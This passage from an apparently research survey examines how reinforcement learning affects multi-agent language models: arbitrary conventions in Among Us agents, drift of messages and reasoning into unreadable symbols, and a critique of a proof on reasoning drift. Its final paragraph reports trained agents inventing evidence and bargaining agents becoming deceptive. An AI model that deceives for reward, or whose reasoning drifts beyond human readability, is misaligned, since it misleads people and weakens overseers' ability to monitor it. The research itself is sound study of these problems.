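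Pretraining did not prevent arbitrary conventions either. Some groups learned to stay silent, and others waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. Groups using either convention won almost every game against an imposter that didn't know it, but the convention would fail against an imposter that did, or with a crewmate from another group. Freezing one crewmate forced the others to behave in a way an outsider could follow.

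### Whether messages stay readable and truthful

Learning to act can also damage an agent's language. The Among Us agents choose each action by producing a special symbol from the same vocabulary they use for speech. As training made these symbols more likely during play, they also began to appear in conversations, making the messages unreadable. Sarkar and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model to predict its next observation, which kept training it on ordinary sentences. Learning to act also shaped the messages of Lowe and colleagues' agents, through shared layers, but it made those messages look informative.

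The penalty for moving away from the original model was just as important. When its weight was too low, every model trained by reinforcement learning stopped writing in English after a few iterations and produced random symbols, and its performance stopped improving. The symbols were not a more efficient code. In some of Piche and colleagues' unsuccessful runs, the models also stopped producing normal language, but the cause was a numerical mismatch between the program that generated text and the program that trained the model on it.

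Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that if a language model writes out its reasoning before answering and only the answer earns reward, the reasoning can drift any distance from human language without lowering the reward. Training on a fixed set of written examples, by contrast, limits this drift. They also found that separate runs from the same model and data developed different ways of writing, much as agents without a language develop different codes.

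Sullivan and Koller's theorems concern reasoning that a model writes for itself. A message, however, has to make sense to a listener, and a listener that keeps its ordinary understanding of English should keep the speaker from drifting far from ordinary usage. If both learn together, the listener can adapt to each change, and both may drift. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou and others in which the meanings of words changed while language models learned to play a game together.

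They also prove that any fixed limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may necessarily reduce performance. The proof doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people give the right answer to a question 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%. As a model's probability of giving the wrong answer approaches zero, its measured drift grows without limit, even if it explains every step in plain English.

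Keeping messages close to ordinary English does not make them truthful. The penalty on language drift in Among Us did not stop crewmates from inventing evidence, and the bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* became deceptive even though their training also kept them close to the original model. A lie can be as close to ordinary language as an honest sentence, so a designer who wants truthful messages has to check them against the facts or make sure that lying doesn't increase the agents' reward.
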